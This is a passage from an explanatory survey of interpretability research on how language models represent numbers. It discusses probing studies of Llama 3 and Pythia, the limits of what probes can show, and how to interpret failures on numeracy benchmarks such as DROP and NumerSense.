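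The last result doesn't rule out an approximate measure of magnitude. The whole-number probe was counted correct only if it picked the exact value out of 2,000, and a probe with a typical error of 2.3% would almost always fail for a number like 1,580. A model could use digits for exact answers and also represent size roughly, and Levy and Geva accept that several representations may coexist. Cacioli's work doesn't rule out representations of individual digits either. He found that logarithmic size explained much more of the distance between states than the number of digits did, but he didn't test whether the particular digits in a number also mattered.

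Levy and Geva also checked whether Llama 3 uses the digit codes. They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5 from that digit, and asked the model for the number plus zero. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the predicted number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and a number close to it about half the time. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. The codes therefore influence the output but don't fully determine it.

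Embeddings can also contain a regular pattern that a probe cannot use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined. The same patterns appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. When they trained several types of network on the same text, a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The probe did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger.

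### What a probe cannot show

A model's internal states can contain information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's states 82.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When the training sentences had varied in tense, the probe scored 82.9%.

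Much of that information came from the pre-trained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, similarly warns that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing. A number's size can help a language model make many other predictions, such as whether "dollars" or "million" comes next, so the model may encode the size without using it in comparisons.

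The last step of a language model helps to explain how it can contain information that its answers don't reflect. To choose between "are" and "is", the model calculates a score for each word from its final internal state h, and prefers "are" if

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0,

where w_are and w_is are the output weights for the two words. A probe learns its own weights, so it can find information that this particular difference misses. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, observed this early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at random. The lag mostly disappeared later in training, so it can't by itself explain the gap in the finished models that Yuchi and colleagues tested.

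Levy and Geva, as well as Sasaki and colleagues, altered models' states to see whether the answers changed, but Yuchi and colleagues did not. Their results therefore do not show how much the models rely on the information about size in their states.

### Reading a failed benchmark item

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal states contain the information needed for the right one. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to predict the correct results of arithmetic problems from the states of Llama 3.2 3B. When the model's answer was wrong, a probe at one or more layers still predicted the correct result in 56.8% of cases for subtraction, 26.3% for multiplication and 94.4% for division.

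The percentage for subtraction is based on few errors, because the model got 99.8% of subtractions right. It got only 5.9% of divisions right, which may reflect trouble with the form of the question as well as with the arithmetic. The probes also had a chance to succeed at every layer, and a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which layer to trust. Still, the result for multiplication suggests that about three quarters of the multiplication errors were not simply failures to output an answer the model had already found.

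A small model's wrong answer when comparing 5.7 × 10^2 with 580 is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about their sizes. A tester can learn more by giving the model several examples or letting it write out the notation conversion first. If it still fails, but only on very close pairs, imprecise information is the more likely cause.

A model that fails a DROP question probably has the relevant number available, so it is more likely to have chosen the wrong number or operation. Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes to recover numbers that models had just read in ordinary text, including text from DROP, and these were more than 80% accurate at most layers. But the probes covered only whole numbers below 1,000, and those trained only on artificial sums worked much less well on ordinary text, so the finding may not hold for unusual numerals.

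These experiments don't explain failures on NumerSense. The probes decode the size of a numeral in the text, but "A bird has ___ legs" contains no numeral. A model could represent the difference between two and four perfectly and still not have stored the fact that birds have two legs. The generated-knowledge experiments are more relevant to NumerSense, because they showed that GPT-3 had stored some facts that it didn't use when given only the question.
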